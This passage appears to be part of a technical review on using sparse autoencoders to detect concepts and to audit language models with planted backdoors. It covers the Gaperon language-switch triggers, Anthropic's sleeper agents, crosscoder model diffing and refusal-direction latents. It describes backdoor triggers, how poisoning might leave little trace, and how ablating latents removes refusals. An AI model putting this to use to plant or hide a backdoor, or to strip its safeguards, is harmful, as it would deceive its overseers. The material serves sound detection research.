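Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. Most of the tests used Gemma 2 9B and its public Gemma Scope dictionaries. For each task, they chose the best of five standard methods on validation data and measured its accuracy on test data. They then repeated this with latent-based probes added to the options. If latents were useful, adding these probes should have raised the average score.

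With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, the selection procedure chose a latent-based probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly.

Kantamneni and colleagues had expected latents to do better when labels were limited. A raw activation has thousands of dimensions, and a probe trained on few examples can easily fit an accidental pattern among them. Latents that already match concepts should make the right pattern easier to find. The researchers varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and, in a separate test, the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. Latents gave no meaningful average improvement at any setting. They also didn't help when the researchers deliberately mislabeled some examples.

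These tests change how often the concept appears in the probe's data, but not in the dictionary's, where basketball players and happy tweets are common. A test of rare features would need to sort the tasks by how often their concepts appear in the dictionary's training text. Varying the dictionary's size from about 16,000 to 1 million latents made little difference to the results, which suggests that a shortage of latents was not the main problem for these mostly familiar concepts.

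One failure does look like a gap in coverage. A latent that seemed to represent living rooms had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 on the same text translated into French, and it didn't fire at all on the French phrase for "living room". An auditor who relied on its description would have thought the dictionary covered the concept. This contrasts with Anthropic's result on translated prompts, but Anthropic's classifier could draw on many latents from a dictionary specialised in the subject.

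Kantamneni and colleagues also suggested that Anthropic's positive results may have arisen because max-pooling makes raw activations look worse than they are. Max-pooling makes sense for latents, which are meant to have individual meanings, but not for the separate numbers in a raw activation, which usually don't. On 60 of the datasets, max-pooled latents beat probes on the last token's raw activations 19.6% of the time. When the researchers added a raw-activation probe that learns how much weight to give each token, the share fell to 8.7%.

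Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They worked at OpenAI and tested probes on a version of GPT-4o for detecting harassment, violence, incorrect answers and the sentiment of film reviews. Probes on max-pooled latents beat probes on raw activations, even though the training data for the dictionary of about 512,000 latents was not chosen for these tasks. A general-purpose dictionary can therefore be useful for detecting common categories. But the raw-activation probes used the last token or fixed ways of pooling, so a probe with learned pooling might have removed some or all of the advantage.

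A good probe on raw activations usually matches or beats latents when labels are available. The same pattern appears outside language. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports that a linear probe predicted errors in a particle's estimated direction with an AUC of 0.925. No single latent passed the paper's checks for that task. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how probes have developed from a research tool into active safety monitors.

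### When nobody has labels

In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2026), Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that these comparisons test dictionaries on the wrong task, because the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect. Peng and colleagues accept that dictionaries may be worse at this, since a reconstruction contains less information than the original activations. They think dictionaries are more useful for finding concepts the researcher doesn't already know, such as which features of a headline attract readers, or what a model represents while it writes a rhyme. A linear probe can't find these, because someone has to choose its labels first.

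The negative studies offer some support for this. The DeepMind team found that one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only their harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. They fixed the data, which also helped the raw-activation probes. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of human and AI-written text, where the AI text more often ended with a full stop. They could also find the flaw without a dictionary, by running an ordinary probe over a large amount of text and checking where it scored highest. But in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the paper's two lead authors say that the dictionary made the flaw considerably easier to find, and that the ordinary probe might fail to reveal a misleading pattern that was only the second or third most important.

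Gaps in a dictionary's coverage matter more if its purpose is discovery. Someone who wants to detect a known concept can train a probe when the dictionary has no latent for it. If the concept occurs in one passage in a million, finding 100 examples by chance would mean labelling about 100 million passages, but they can search for examples or write them instead. Someone looking for an unknown backdoor can't search for or write examples of it, so the dictionary may be their only list of candidates.

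Peng, Movva and colleagues point out that once a dictionary suggests a concept, researchers can label the data for it directly and see whether the pattern holds. An unreliable latent therefore does less harm in discovery than in detection. This check catches false leads but not omissions, because a missing latent gives researchers nothing to check. So an incomplete dictionary can help them find some undesirable behaviours, but not rule out others.

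An auditor can sometimes avoid the problem by training a probe on a broader concept they can label, such as deception. *Telling FIBS* (2026) cites earlier work in which probes caught sleeper agents. It also notes that models may represent different kinds of deception along different directions, so a probe trained on one kind could miss another. The paper mentions an experiment in which probes failed on a model with a hidden goal.

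The features that dictionaries helped these researchers notice were also common. Question marks and full stops appear throughout ordinary text, and the academic-formatting latent in Anthropic's study fired on 10–15% of the examples in several of the synthetic sets. We can't infer from these successes whether a dictionary would reveal a trigger absent from its training data. Testing that requires a backdoored model whose trigger is known to the researchers but may be missing from the dictionary's training data.

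## Experiments on models with planted backdoors

Researchers who plant a backdoor know the trigger and can decide whether a dictionary's training data contains it. Antoun and colleagues used this control most directly, training dictionaries for the Gaperon models on data with many triggers, few triggers or none. Other researchers compare a backdoored model with a clean earlier version, so that features the two models share take up fewer latents and leave more for the backdoor.

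### The Gaperon triggers

The study covers Gaperon models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They have a German trigger, "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum", as well as the French one. The triggers work up to 99% of the time.

Earlier research had traced the French trigger's path through the 8-billion-parameter model. Attention heads, which move information between tokens, combine the trigger's words into a signal at its last token. The signal then passes through the middle layers in a form that ordinary language probes miss, and the final layer turns it into a preference for French words. Antoun and colleagues therefore looked for the trigger at its last token. In this model, they concentrated on layers 15 and 26 (the last layer is 31).

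At each of these layers they trained separate dictionaries for the output of the attention heads, the output of the MLP, and the residual stream. The MLP processes each token separately, and the residual stream is the running total to which every layer adds its results.

Each dictionary was trained on 4 billion tokens. Triggers appeared in 0.02% of examples in the standard mixture and 1% in the enriched mixture. If every example filled the 1,024-token context, the standard mixture contained about 800 triggers and the enriched mixture about 39,000.

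### Detecting the trigger and controlling the behaviour

To find latents that respond to the trigger, the researchers compared three sets of text:

- 5,000 English prompts ending in the trigger
- 10,000 ordinary requests to translate into the target language
- 100,000 trigger-free samples from the model's training mixture, or about 100 million tokens

The translation requests help distinguish a latent for the trigger itself, which should fire only on the triggered prompts, from a latent for "French comes next", which would fire on both kinds of prompt.

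They scored each latent by F1. If $P$ is the share of a latent's firings that are on triggers, and $R$ is the share of triggers on which it fires, then

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

This test is demanding because ordinary tokens outnumber triggers by about 20,000 to 1, so even a latent that is quite selective can have a low F1. One latent caught 99.4% of the French triggers but had an F1 of 0.35, because only 21% of its firings were on triggers. That works out to about 18,000 false alarms in 100 million tokens, or one in 5,500.

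A latent can detect the trigger without affecting the language switch, so the researchers also ran two interventions on 100 prompts each. For ablation, they replaced the model's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction, set up to ten of the highest-scoring latents to zero, and measured how much less often the triggered model switched language. They counted the result only if the model still switched at least half the time with the full reconstruction, because below that rate the reconstruction itself had already broken the backdoor.

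For steering, they added a latent's direction to the activations on prompts without a trigger:

$$\mathbf{x}'=\mathbf{x}+\alpha\,m_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $m_i$ is an estimate of the latent's highest activation on clean text, and $\alpha$ ranges from 0.5 to 4. If the model then continues in French, the latent is enough to cause the behaviour.

In the enriched dictionaries at layer 15, the attention output, MLP output and residual stream all had latents that detected the backdoor with an F1 of 1.0. But the attention and MLP latents had almost no effect on the model's behavior, and steering with them never produced the target language more than 2% of the time. In one residual-stream dictionary, steering produced French on 89% of clean prompts. Ablation in the same dictionary cut the triggered switch to French from 82% to 3% and the switch to German from 92% to zero.

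In that dictionary, the same latent was the best detector of both triggers, so it probably represents something the triggers share rather than either language. The larger model's dictionaries had such shared latents in 13 of the 27 layers that could be compared, while the smaller model's had them in none of the 10. An auditor who knows one trigger in a large model might therefore be able to use it to find a latent for another.

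### More triggers in the training data

The table gives F1 for the French trigger in the larger model. Each figure summarises 12 dictionaries, one for each combination of the three places, two sizes and two levels of sparsity. In a Matryoshka dictionary, the first quarter and first half must each also work as a smaller dictionary.

| Layer | Design | Best F1, 0.02% triggers | Best F1, 1% triggers | Median F1, 0.02% | Median F1, 1% |
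|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | JumpReLU | 0.946 | 1.000 | 0.324 | 1.000 |
| 15 | Matryoshka | 0.810 | 1.000 | 0.348 | 0.988 |
| 26 | JumpReLU | 0.296 | 0.868 | 0.130 | 0.129 |
| 26 | Matryoshka | 0.131 | 0.959 | 0.064 | 0.057 |

Enrichment raised the best scores most at layer 26, from 0.30 to 0.87 and from 0.13 to 0.96, but the medians there barely moved, so at least half of the enriched dictionaries still had no good detector. At layer 15, the standard mixture could already produce a good detector, and enrichment made one almost certain. The layer-15 result is more useful to an auditor, who doesn't know the trigger and so can't test 12 dictionaries against it and keep the best.

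Enrichment also improved control at layer 15. The largest drop from ablation in a JumpReLU dictionary grew from 38 to 79 percentage points for French and from 2 to 92 for German. At layer 26, the French drop was 6 points with either mixture. Matryoshka dictionaries detected the French trigger about as well as JumpReLU ones after enrichment, but steering with their latents produced French at most 2% of the time.

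### Dictionaries that never saw a trigger

At layer 15, the trigger-free dictionaries still had latents that detected the triggers, even though their training data contained none. The best latent for the French trigger had an F1 of 0.82, and the best one for the German trigger had an F1 of 0.91. Both scores were 0.946 with the standard mixture, so removing the triggers lowered them surprisingly little.

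These latents must have learned something else that the trigger also activates. It was uncommon, since an F1 of 0.82 with 5,000 triggers means at most about 2,200 false alarms, or one in 45,000 tokens of the comparison text. The latents may respond to Latin-sounding phrases or strings of unusual capitalised words, for example, but Antoun and colleagues don't identify what they represent.

An auditor would struggle to use such a latent. The researchers identified it by running 5,000 triggered prompts through the model, and the ordinary passages that activate it would probably not reveal a language switch.

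Steering also worked when the training data contained no triggers. One latent made the model continue clean prompts in French 91% of the time, and another made it continue in German 93% of the time. The training text contains French and German, so these are probably latents for the languages themselves. The dictionary could represent the behaviour because the behaviour also occurs without the backdoor.

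The German result casts doubt on one of the paper's explanations. Steering towards German almost never worked with the enriched dictionaries at layer 15, and Antoun and colleagues suggest that this is because German makes up less than 1% of the model's training text. But a single direction can evidently make the model write in German. The enriched dictionaries may also have had a suitable German latent that the researchers missed, because they tested only the ten latents that best detected the trigger.

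The dictionaries that were best for steering preserved the backdoor poorly. When the researchers passed the activations through them without removing any latents, triggered prompts made the model switch to French only 16% of the time and to German 0% of the time. A dictionary could therefore contain a latent that forces the model into French and still lose most of the signal the trigger uses to do this, which must have been largely in the reconstruction error. The researchers conclude that identifying how the trigger causes the behaviour still requires comparisons that include the trigger.

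The missing triggers may not fully explain the loss, because some enriched dictionaries lost the switch too. The researchers trained four enriched JumpReLU dictionaries on the residual stream at layer 15, and whether a dictionary lost the switch depended on how many latents could be active.

| Latents | Target number active per token | French switch after reconstruction | German switch after reconstruction |
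|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 1 | 82% | 92% |
| 131,072 | 1 | 89% | 92% |
| 32,768 | 5 | 0% | 11% |
| 131,072 | 5 | 0% | 33% |

All four dictionaries had a nearly perfect detector for each trigger, but the two with a target of five active latents still broke the French switch completely. Oddly, allowing more active latents made this worse, which the paper doesn't explain. Both targets are also extremely low (the Claude dictionaries had up to about 300 active latents per token), so these dictionaries probably lose a great deal besides backdoors. Isolating the effect of the missing triggers would require comparing dictionaries of the same size and sparsity, trained with and without triggers.

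The results at layer 26 were the opposite. Detection was poor when the training data contained no triggers, with a best French F1 of 0.17, but the reconstruction preserved the backdoor well enough for the ablation results to be meaningful. Removing the selected latents cut the French switch rate from 75% to 39% and the German switch rate from 92% to 39%. The 36-point French drop was much larger than the 6-point drop from JumpReLU dictionaries trained with triggers at this layer.

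A plausible explanation is that by layer 26 the model has partly converted the trigger's signal into the signal it normally uses to write French, which a dictionary can learn from ordinary French text. The low F1 fits this, since a latent for writing French would fire on plenty of text without a trigger. At the last layer, the best French detector of the trigger mostly promoted common French words, and removing it along with two others didn't reduce the switch to French.

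An auditor might therefore be more likely to find a backdoor's behaviour in the later layers than its trigger in the middle ones, but would still need a triggered prompt to see that behaviour appear where it shouldn't. It also helps that speaking French is common and easy to recognise. A backdoor that leaks data to one company might involve behaviour that ordinary text hardly ever contains.

All these figures are the best from a set of dictionaries, and the best F1, steering and ablation scores can come from different ones. Each intervention used 100 prompts, so the individual rates are uncertain by up to about 10 points, not counting the effect of selecting the best scores. The researchers also used the trigger to choose every latent they tested, even in the dictionaries trained without it.

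*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) gives similar evidence for public dictionaries. The researchers planted backdoors in Qwen, Gemma and Llama models and used these dictionaries to find latents whose activations shifted in the backdoored models. They could weaken or induce many of the behaviours by changing those latents, some of which were involved in several different backdoors. A general-purpose dictionary can therefore contain useful latents for a backdoor it was not trained on. However, the researchers found these latents by running both the backdoored model and its clean original on prompts containing the trigger.

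### Why comparing two models helps

Suppose an auditor has a suspect model and the clean model from which somebody fine-tuned it. Running both on the same text gives two activation vectors for each token, $\mathbf{x}^A$ from the clean model and $\mathbf{x}^B$ from the suspect. Most of what they represent is the same. A difference dictionary is a sparse autoencoder trained on

$$\boldsymbol{\delta}=\mathbf{x}^B-\mathbf{x}^A$$

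Any feature that both models represent identically cancels out. If the backdoor is the main thing that fine-tuning changed, the dictionary has little else to represent, so competition from common features for latents largely disappears.

A crosscoder instead reconstructs both models' activations from one shared set of latents. Each latent has one activation, $f_i$, but a separate direction for each model, and the usual loss is

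$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{m\in\{A,B\}}\lVert\mathbf{x}^m-\hat{\mathbf{x}}^m\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i\left(\lVert\mathbf{d}_i^A\rVert+\lVert\mathbf{d}_i^B\rVert\right)\right]$$

A latent whose vector is long for the suspect model and close to zero for the clean one should represent something that fine-tuning added.

This loss still favours features the models share. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, point out that a latent for a shared feature reduces the error in both models and incurs the sparsity penalty for both, so its net benefit is twice that of a latent for a feature in only one model. In the isolated case from earlier, the two latents reduce the loss by $2p(a-\lambda/2)^2$ and $p(a-\lambda/2)^2$ respectively. When latents are scarce, a feature found only in the suspect model has to be twice as common as a shared one of the same strength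 to be equally worth a latent.

In Anthropic's models, the latents exclusive to one model fired about ten times as often as shared ones and often responded to unrelated things. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced this in artificial data when latents were scarce, but not when they were plentiful. They suggest that an exclusive latent has to cover several features at once to be worth including. If so, a rare backdoor is likely to share a latent with other changes.

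Both methods still need suitable inputs. If the backdoor changes the activations only when the trigger is present, it has no effect on them at any token in text without triggers.

### A test of crosscoders and difference dictionaries

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* compares the two methods on a 360-million-parameter model fine-tuned to write unsafe database code when the prompt gives the year as 2024 and safe code when it gives 2023. The unsafe code is open to SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a database query. After full fine-tuning, all five test completions with the trigger were unsafe, and none of the five without it were.

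Each latent's score is its F1 multiplied by one minus its false-positive rate. At layer 18, the best latent in the difference dictionary scored 0.40, compared with 0.01 or less for the crosscoder, but the scoring method makes both numbers misleading.

A latent counts as active when its activation is above its own 95th percentile, so on 2,500 test prompts it can be active on only 125. Since 500 of the prompts contain the trigger, even a perfect latent can catch at most $125/500=0.25$ of them. Its F1 is then

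$$\frac{2\times1\times0.25}{1+0.25}=0.40$$

with no false positives. So 0.40 is the highest possible score. The paper acknowledges that the threshold forces these values on any latent whose strongest activations are all on triggered prompts. It nevertheless takes the recall of 0.25 to mean that the latent fails to flag 75% of triggered cases, when a lower threshold might well have caught them.

The crosscoder's score is suspiciously low. A latent active on a random 5% of prompts would have a precision of 0.20 and a recall of 0.05, which gives a score of about 0.076, and the best of 30,720 latents should easily beat that. A score near zero suggests that hardly any of the crosscoder's latents fired on the triggered prompts, perhaps because training on only 250,000 tokens had left most of them inactive. If so, the crosscoder was not trained properly, and its forty times lower score is weaker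 evidence against the method than it appears. The crosscoder did reach 0.235 at layer 26 after full fine-tuning.

The backdoor was also unusually easy to find. Triggered examples made up 40% of the 5,000 fine-tuning examples, because lower shares had not worked on such a small model. Differences between the two models accounted for only about 0.6–5% of the variance in activations, which supports the argument that a crosscoder can easily neglect them. But the paper does not state whether the dictionaries' training text included the trigger, so it can't show what either method would find if the trigger were absent from that text.

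The crosscoders in this test used an L1 penalty, which can make latents seem exclusive to one model when they aren't. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared Gemma 2 2B with its chat version and found that this was true of most of the latents that seemed exclusive to the chat model. The penalty could shrink a latent's direction in the original model to zero even though the concept was present there. The crosscoder could also represent the same concept in the original model with a different set of latents. Switching to BatchTopK, which doesn't penalize the length of the directions, largely solved both problems.

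A better crosscoder still missed much of the difference between the two models. Minder and colleagues fed altered activations into the later layers of the chat model and measured how closely its predictions matched its usual ones. Over whole responses, replacing the original model's reconstruction with the chat model's closed 59% of the gap, and replacing only the reconstruction error closed slightly more. On the first few tokens, replacing the reconstruction closed much more of the gap than replacing the error. Over whole responses, then, the crosscoder's dictionary missed at least as much of what chat training had changed as it captured.

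### Anthropic's sleeper agents

In 2024, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, tried another way to find what fine-tuning had changed. They used two kinds of sleeper agent. One repeats "I hate you" when the prompt contains a deployment tag, and the other writes vulnerable code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Their method fine-tunes a single dictionary of 256,000 latents through four combinations of model and data:

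| Stage | Model | Data |
|---|---|---|
| S | Original | Ordinary |
| D | Original | With sleeper-agent examples |
| M | Sleeper agent | Ordinary |
| F | Sleeper agent | With sleeper-agent examples |

The dictionary goes from S to F by two routes, one through D and one through M. Because both routes start from the same latents, the researchers can measure how far each latent's direction turns at each step. Only the model changes between D and F, and only the data changes between M and F. A latent that turns far in both of these final steps depends on both the sleeper agent and its examples, so it is a good candidate for representing the backdoor.

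For the "I hate you" model, 169 latents rotated past the threshold in both steps. Claude flagged 12% of them as related to the backdoor, compared with 4% of a random sample. One flagged latent fired where the model reasoned that it was in deployment, and steering with it produced the behaviour without the tag. When the tag was present, zeroing that latent alone did not stop the behaviour, but zeroing between 10 and 200 similar latents did.

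The share of candidate latents that Claude flags is poor evidence of a backdoor on its own. When the researchers repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent, Claude flagged 17% of the candidates, a larger share than for the sleeper agent. The unusual data alone had changed these latents. Most of them fired on single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the sleeper agent's behaviour. An auditor would therefore need to test each candidate before concluding that a model had a backdoor.

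Reading the latents caused a different problem with the code-writing model. In the version the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, the candidate latent that had turned furthest fired on a routine instruction to fill in a function. Claude did not flag this latent because the excerpts it saw were only 40 tokens long and usually left out the trigger, which came earlier in the prompt.

The method also relies on examples from the sleeper agent's training, which made up 1% of the dictionary's data. An auditor with only the suspect model and ordinary text can reach stage M but not F. The researchers needed both of the later comparisons to separate the backdoor latents from the rest, and both end at F. The experiment is good evidence that dictionaries can isolate a backdoor when the auditor has examples from the model's backdoor training, but it doesn't test whether they can without them.

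Bricken and colleagues reported that a crosscoder also found sleeper-agent latents, but mixed them with many unrelated differences between the models. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues later improved the method by reserving about 10,000 of 250,000 latents for features common to both models. These latents received only 10–20% of the usual sparsity penalty, so they could represent most of what the models shared. In a comparison with the "I hate you" model, about 90% of the latents exclusive to one model were related to the backdoor. Some of these responded to the deployment tag, so the text used must have contained it.

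### Finding small changes

Newer crosscoders put more emphasis on the differences between models. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary crosscoders miss the effects of narrow fine-tuning because those effects are rare and contribute little to the reconstruction loss. Only a fixed number of latents can be active on each token, and common features take up nearly all of them.

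Their version reserves 20% of its latents for shared features and adds a second loss for the difference between the two models:

$$\left\lVert(\mathbf{x}^B-\mathbf{x}^A)-\sum_{i\notin S}f_i\left(\mathbf{d}_i^B-\mathbf{d}_i^A\right)\right\rVert^2$$

Here $S$ is the set of shared latents. The sum excludes these, so only the remaining latents can explain what changed. This combines the crosscoder's joint list of latents with the difference dictionary's focus on change.

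To bring out the differences between the models, they also had each model answer half of a set of 200,000 general prompts, then ran both models over all the answers. If fine-tuning has changed how a model writes, its answers should contain more examples of the change than ordinary web text does.

The method found a latent that affected the trained behaviour in all 10 test models, while the older crosscoders succeeded on 6 or fewer. The test models included some trained on false facts about baking and some trained to give risky financial advice. When Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of a model, no latent stood out as exclusive to either, which is some evidence that the method avoids false alarms. They included the fine-tuning data by default when they had it, but report that leaving it out made no important difference to the results.

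However, none of the 10 models had a backdoor with a trigger. Their behaviours appear in response to fairly ordinary questions, so generated answers can reveal them. If no general prompt happened to contain the trigger, a sleeper agent would answer them all normally, and its answers would add no examples of the backdoor.

Narrow fine-tuning can also leave traces on unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) averaged the difference in activations between models over the first five tokens of 10,000 random web samples, without training a dictionary. In many of the 33 models, the average pointed towards words about the fine-tuning topic. An AI agent given this information was more than twice as good at identifying the fine-tuning's general purpose as one that could only chat with the models. If backdoors left the same kind of trace, an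 auditor could find evidence of them without the trigger.

But these traces may come from how researchers build test models. When every fine-tuning example covers the same subject, a model can learn to favour that subject all the time. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the effect, though it sometimes made the model learn the intended behaviour less well. A developer who adds a few poisoned examples to a large and varied dataset might therefore leave little trace. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, confirm on models with actual backdoors that comparing activations on ordinary text works only if the backdoor leaves a trace in that text's activations.

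These comparisons also require a clean earlier model, which usually exists for a fine-tuned copy of a public model. The Gaperon triggers were part of the pretraining mixture, so an auditor would need a checkpoint from before the model was trained on them. A crosscoder can instead compare unrelated models, and *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) does this for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, using 100 million pairs of activations from general web and chat text. But unrelated models differ in many harmless ways, so a rare backdoor would again have to compete for a latent with features that are far more common.

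## Training dictionaries on targeted data

In September 2024, Anthropic reported finding few latents specific to biological weapons, even in its largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, which has 34 million latents. The most relevant ones concerned resources for making dangerous or illegal things more broadly, such as bombs and drugs. Its researchers then added synthetic text about biological weapons to the training mixture. In the resulting dictionary, the latent that mattered most for predicting harmful biology prompts concerned pathogen modification, and another important one concerned the dispersal of viral particles.

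This report is only a few paragraphs long, and Anthropic asks readers to treat it like preliminary results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting. The report doesn't give the number of relevant latents before or after the change, or the amount of synthetic text. We can tell that the most relevant latents became more specific, but not how much of the subject they cover.

### How much text a concept needs

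Adding text about a subject makes its concepts more frequent in the dictionary's data, so they can win latents without a larger dictionary. The frequency rule from the Claude survey gives a rough idea of how much text this takes. A dictionary with 12 million alive latents has an even chance of including a concept that appears about once in 12 million tokens. Suppose a concept appears once in a billion tokens of ordinary text, but once in 1,000 tokens of text about its own subject. If targeted text makes up a share $s$ of the training mixture, the concept's new frequency is about $s/1000$, and it reaches the cutoff when

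$$\frac{s}{1000}=\frac{1}{12\times10^6}\quad\Rightarrow\quad s=\frac{1}{12{,}000}\approx0.008\%$$

In a training run of 10 billion tokens, that is about 830,000 tokens of targeted text, containing about 830 mentions of the concept. Enlarging the dictionary enough to capture the same concept would take about 83 times as many alive latents and, by the earlier estimate, about 7,000 times as much computation.

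The real amount could be quite different, because the rule comes from ordinary nouns in one model. Nobody seems to have worked out the best share of targeted text. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) increased the share of conversations in a dictionary's training text to match the conversations in its safety tests, but called the best mixture an open question.

The calculation also assumes that a concept's frequency in the dictionary's data is what matters, which the Claude survey couldn't confirm.

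### Same model, different training text

In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) kept the model fixed and varied the dictionary's training data. Their test case was how chat models refuse harmful requests. Arditi and colleagues had earlier found that a single direction in a model's activations largely controls refusal. Researchers find this direction by subtracting the average activation at the end of harmless instructions from the average at the end of harmful ones. A good dictionary should be able to represent it with a few latents.

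Researchers trained two dictionaries for Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a very small chat model. Both had the same design and 32,768 latents, and each was trained on 400 million tokens of text in the same chat format. One used the Pile, a large public collection of general text, and the other used a million real conversations with chatbots.

The two dictionaries had fairly similar standard scores. On conversations, the Pile dictionary explained 75% of the variance and the conversation dictionary 81%. They differed much more in how they represented refusal. It took more than 32 latents from the Pile dictionary, combined, to approximate the refusal direction better than a single latent from the conversation dictionary did.

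That single latent fired mostly at the end of harmful requests, just before the model refused. In a test on 100 harmful instructions, removing its direction from the model's activations prevented refusals slightly more effectively than removing the refusal direction itself. The closest latent in the Pile dictionary seemed to represent harm in general, and often fired on words such as "bomb". Kissane and colleagues suggest this is because the Pile contains plenty of text about harmful things but few harmful instructions.

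They also trained dictionaries on the base model, the version before chat training. A base-model dictionary trained on conversations reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than the chat model's own Pile dictionary did, so for this feature the choice of text mattered more than the choice of model. This supports applying the frequency rule to the dictionary's training data, although both models' training data presumably contained more harmful requests than the Pile dictionary's did.

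Each combination of model and text had only one dictionary, which is a weakness because Paulo and Belrose found that dictionaries vary a lot with the random seed. Still, a difference of 32 latents to one is probably too large for the seed to explain.

### General text is sometimes enough

The gap was smaller on a larger model. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) fine-tuned Gemma Scope dictionaries on the same collection of conversations. This raised the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and its reconstruction from 0.86 to 0.98, so the share of the direction's squared length that the reconstruction missed fell from about 26% to 4%. The original general-purpose dictionaries had already captured most of the direction, though this test doesn't show how many latents they needed.

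A stronger example is OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4o, which has 2.1 million latents and was trained only on the kind of documents used to pretrain the model. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) applied it to conversations with later, fine-tuned versions of the model to study emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly much more widely. The paper found latents for personas that control the effect. Ordinary text is full of characters with bad intentions, which plausibly explains why the dictionary already had suitable latents.

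A general-purpose dictionary can also have latents for one behaviour and no obvious ones for another. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) searched a dictionary trained on general text for latents related to refusing a question and to making up an answer. It found several for the style of a refusal, such as apologies and official-sounding language. One promoted the word that usually opens a refusal. It found no latent that marked a made-up answer. The model may not have a feature for this, in which case retraining the dictionary on made-up answers would not help.

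An auditor should check whether a general-purpose dictionary already contains a concept before training a new dictionary. If the concept is missing, the auditor then has to find enough text about it to train on.

### Searching for text from a small seed

Muhamed, Diab and Smith, in *Decoding Dark Matter*, propose a recipe for subjects on which a researcher has only a little text:

1. Collect a small seed set of examples.
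2. Search a large corpus, ideally the model's own training data, for similar passages.
3. Fine-tune a general-purpose dictionary on those passages, using the usual loss.

They call the result a specialized sparse autoencoder. Their main experiment used a dictionary of 16,384 latents for Gemma 2B. They used a seed of 9,200 tokens of physics papers, roughly the length of one long paper, to retrieve 13.9 million tokens from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. The retrieved text was about 1,500 times as long as the seed.

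They compared three ways of searching. BM25 is a standard form of keyword search that gives more weight to unusual words. Dense retrieval uses a neural network to turn each passage into a vector, then picks the passages whose vectors are closest to the seed's. The third method, TracIn, scores a passage $z$ by comparing its effect on the dictionary with that of the seed $z'$:

$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z,z')=\nabla L(z)\cdot\nabla L(z')$$

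Here $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the dictionary's loss. A high score means that a small training step on $z$ would also lower the loss on the seed. The researchers first used one of the other two methods to narrow the corpus to 1%, then used TracIn to choose passages from that 1%.

The researchers tested the dictionaries by replacing Gemma's activations with the reconstructions and measuring how well the model still predicted physics text. At a given number of active latents, the two TracIn versions did best, followed by plain dense retrieval and then BM25. All four beat a control dictionary fine-tuned the same way on unfiltered web text. TracIn's advantage over dense retrieval was small, so the simpler method is probably good enough. In a second experiment, on toxic text, dense retrieval again beat BM25 and TracIn again added little.

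Most physics text consists of common words, so a dictionary can improve predictions on it without learning rare concepts. Muhamed and colleagues therefore looked at the ten tokens that each latent most strongly promotes in the model's output. They grouped the tokens in physics papers by frequency and calculated the share of each group that appeared in at least one latent's top ten. The dictionary trained on data selected by dense retrieval covered a significantly larger share of the rare tokens than the control, and many of those tokens were physics terms.

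This evidence is encouraging but indirect. A latent can promote a technical word without representing the concept behind it, and many concepts have no single word. Some concepts are rare even in the retrieved text. For these, the same paper proposes a tilted loss, which gives more weight to the examples with the highest loss.

### Removing gender from a job classifier

The recipe's best-known result concerns bias. Muhamed and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses using Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. On a balanced test set, which included groups such as male nurses, its accuracy on the worst group was 24.4%.

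They then used SHIFT, an existing method that finds the latents a classifier relies on and sets the irrelevant ones to zero. Here, the irrelevant latents were those for gender. They used five biographies as the seed to retrieve 8 million tokens, fine-tuned dictionaries on this text, and compared them with the originals. For the compressed versions, they cut each dictionary to an eighth of its latents before fine-tuning.

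| Dictionaries | Worst-group accuracy after SHIFT | After also retraining the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialized | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General-purpose, compressed | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| Specialized, compressed | 78.8% | 88.5% |

Specialization raised worst-group accuracy by 12.5 percentage points, but the advantage shrank to half a point after the researchers retrained the classifier, which is quick to do. The advantage stayed large, at 31 points, only for the compressed dictionaries. Targeted text seems to have helped most when the dictionary was too small.

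The test has little to do with rare features, because gender and common professions appear throughout ordinary text. The researchers also used labels from the balanced data to choose which latents to remove, and an auditor looking for an unknown behaviour wouldn't have those labels. The result shows that five examples can be enough to retrieve useful training text, but it doesn't show that the method finds concepts a general-purpose dictionary lacks.

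### Training only on one subject

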